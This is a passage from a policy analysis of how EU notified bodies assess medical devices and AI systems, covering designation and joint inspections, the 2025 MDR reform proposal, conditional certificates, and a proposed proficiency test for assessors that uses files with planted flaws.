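Joint inspections later became compulsory. A new notified body must pass one, and MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) describes a full reassessment three years after designation and every fourth year after that. Designation under the Medical Device Regulation is slow, taking 1,041 days on average, although the most recent body needed only 745. The national authority and the applicant are responsible for most of the longest steps, so the visiting experts are not the main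 cause of the delay. But the European Commission found that the number of failures recorded still varies significantly between member states, and it is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether the notified bodies differ in quality or the inspectors differ in strictness.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 does not provide for joint inspections. If a member state notifies an accredited body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object.

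### The reform of the Medical Device Regulation

The Commission proposed a wider reform of the Regulation on 16 December 2025, partly to make notified bodies' practices more uniform. The proposal is not yet law. The Medical Device Coordination Group would remain the main governing body, with a larger role for the European Medicines Agency, which already runs the expert panels that advise on some high-risk devices.

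In a progress report, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded broad support among member states but wanted more work on the text before they settled a common position. Several countries asked for a clearer division of tasks between the agency and the coordination group, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. BILL, an automated legislation tracker, lists the latest activity on 12 November 2026 and shows the Council still preparing its first-reading position.

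The proposal would also abolish the fixed expiry date of certificates. Notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews, at a depth that depends on the device's risk. Assessors now handle renewals differently from one another, and the change would remove that inconsistency, but they would still need judgement to decide how deeply to review a given device. A full renewal also gives a second reviewer a chance to notice what the first one missed. About 50 experts from notified bodies worked on a response to the reform, coordinated by their association, Team-NB (2026). They know the practical problems well, but their employers earn money from the reviews.

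### Published reasons and conditional certificates

If notified bodies published their reasons, one that accepted bench tests for an insufflator would have to explain why, and others could adopt its reasoning or point out mistakes. The Regulation already requires manufacturers of high-risk and implantable devices to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but the European Commission found that few summaries had been published, partly because the database for them was delayed.

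Refusal counts are hard to interpret without the reasons for refusal. In the same evaluation, a survey counted 1,149 refused applications. In 631 cases the device was outside the notified body's field, in 179 the application was incomplete, and in 148 the manufacturer had misjudged the product's legal status or class. These three reasons account for 83% of the refusals, so the total is a very poor measure of how strictly notified bodies judged the evidence.

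Publishing decisions can reveal trade secrets, and assessors may also copy a published mistake as readily as a good argument. In the United States, many devices reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier one, and the regulator publishes its decisions. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the approval of one version of the DePuy ASR hip, the design behind the journalists' fake implant, through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each step could look small and consistent with the last, even though nobody had tested the final design in patients before it was sold.

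A conditional certificate can help when two assessors agree on what is missing from a file but not on whether to refuse it. For the CV sorter tested only on sales applications, both might accept a certificate limited to sales jobs, with permission to extend it to nursing jobs after a test on 500 nursing applications. Few notified bodies used such conditions under the old Directives, and the Medical Device Coordination Group has been working on guidance about them. An assessor may, however, use a condition to avoid an unwelcome refusal. If the condition is a study after sale, patients bear the risk until the results arrive, and the condition works only if the notified body is willing to cancel the certificate when the results are poor.

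### Giving every assessor the same file

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with each other and, ideally, with the right answer. Medical laboratories routinely take part in such tests. The interviews about the insufflator came close to a proficiency test, but there was no right answer to compare the responses with.

In a 2011 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, and knew which pairs came from the same person. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people in 0.1% of cases, but wrongly excluded prints from the same person in 7.5%. Their rate of agreement alone would not have revealed this difference.

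Assessors may also work more carefully when they know they are being tested. In 1985 Hugh Hansen and colleagues reported on 13 American laboratories that screened urine for drugs. The researchers disguised their test samples as ordinary patients' samples. The share of cocaine samples that each laboratory missed ranged from none to all. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they recognised as tests.

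For AI assessors, an organiser could prepare 12 files on realistic systems, each with a working model that the assessor can run:

- Six contain a planted flaw that should lead to refusal on any reasonable reading. For example, the test data overlap with the training data, or the accuracy figure hides the fact that the model misses most diseased patients.
- Four are sound, so that a body can't do well by refusing everything.
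- Two are borderline and have no correct verdict.

Each notified body would give a verdict on every file, with reasons. A refusal would count as a success only if the reasons identified the flaw. At two and a half days per file, the test would take a body about 30 working days, so it might be practical every two or three years. The organiser could submit a few files through a cover company to see whether bodies take the same care with ordinary applications.

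Agreement alone would be a bad way to score it. Suppose ten notified bodies judge the six flawed files, with one of these three results:

| Result | Average agreement between two bodies | Flaws found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every body passes all six files | 100% | 0% |
| Every body finds the same three flaws | 100% | 50% |
| Each body misses one flaw, at random | 72% | 83% |

The last group agrees least but protects the public best. It also has the most to gain from discussing the results, because for almost every flaw, some bodies can explain to the others what they missed.

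A defensible pass mark for a single body could require it to find at least four of the six flaws and refuse no more than one of the four sound files. A body that finds 80% of such flaws in the long run would find at least four about 90% of the time. One that finds only 29%, the rate of the medical journal reviewers, would do so about 6% of the time. A body that finds half would still have a 34% chance, so an authority should look at several rounds before acting.

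A good result for the whole group would be finding at least 80% of the flaws, refusing no more than 10% of the sound files, and having no flaw that most bodies missed. If most bodies missed the overlap between training and test data, they would need to be taught about it, and more meetings among themselves would probably not help.

The borderline files would help show where disagreement comes from. If the bodies found the planted flaws, passed the sound files and disagreed only on the borderline ones, the likely cause would be the wording of the law or the standard, and a common specification could resolve the disagreement. If they also disagreed on files with a clear flaw, a new definition of "appropriate" would help little.
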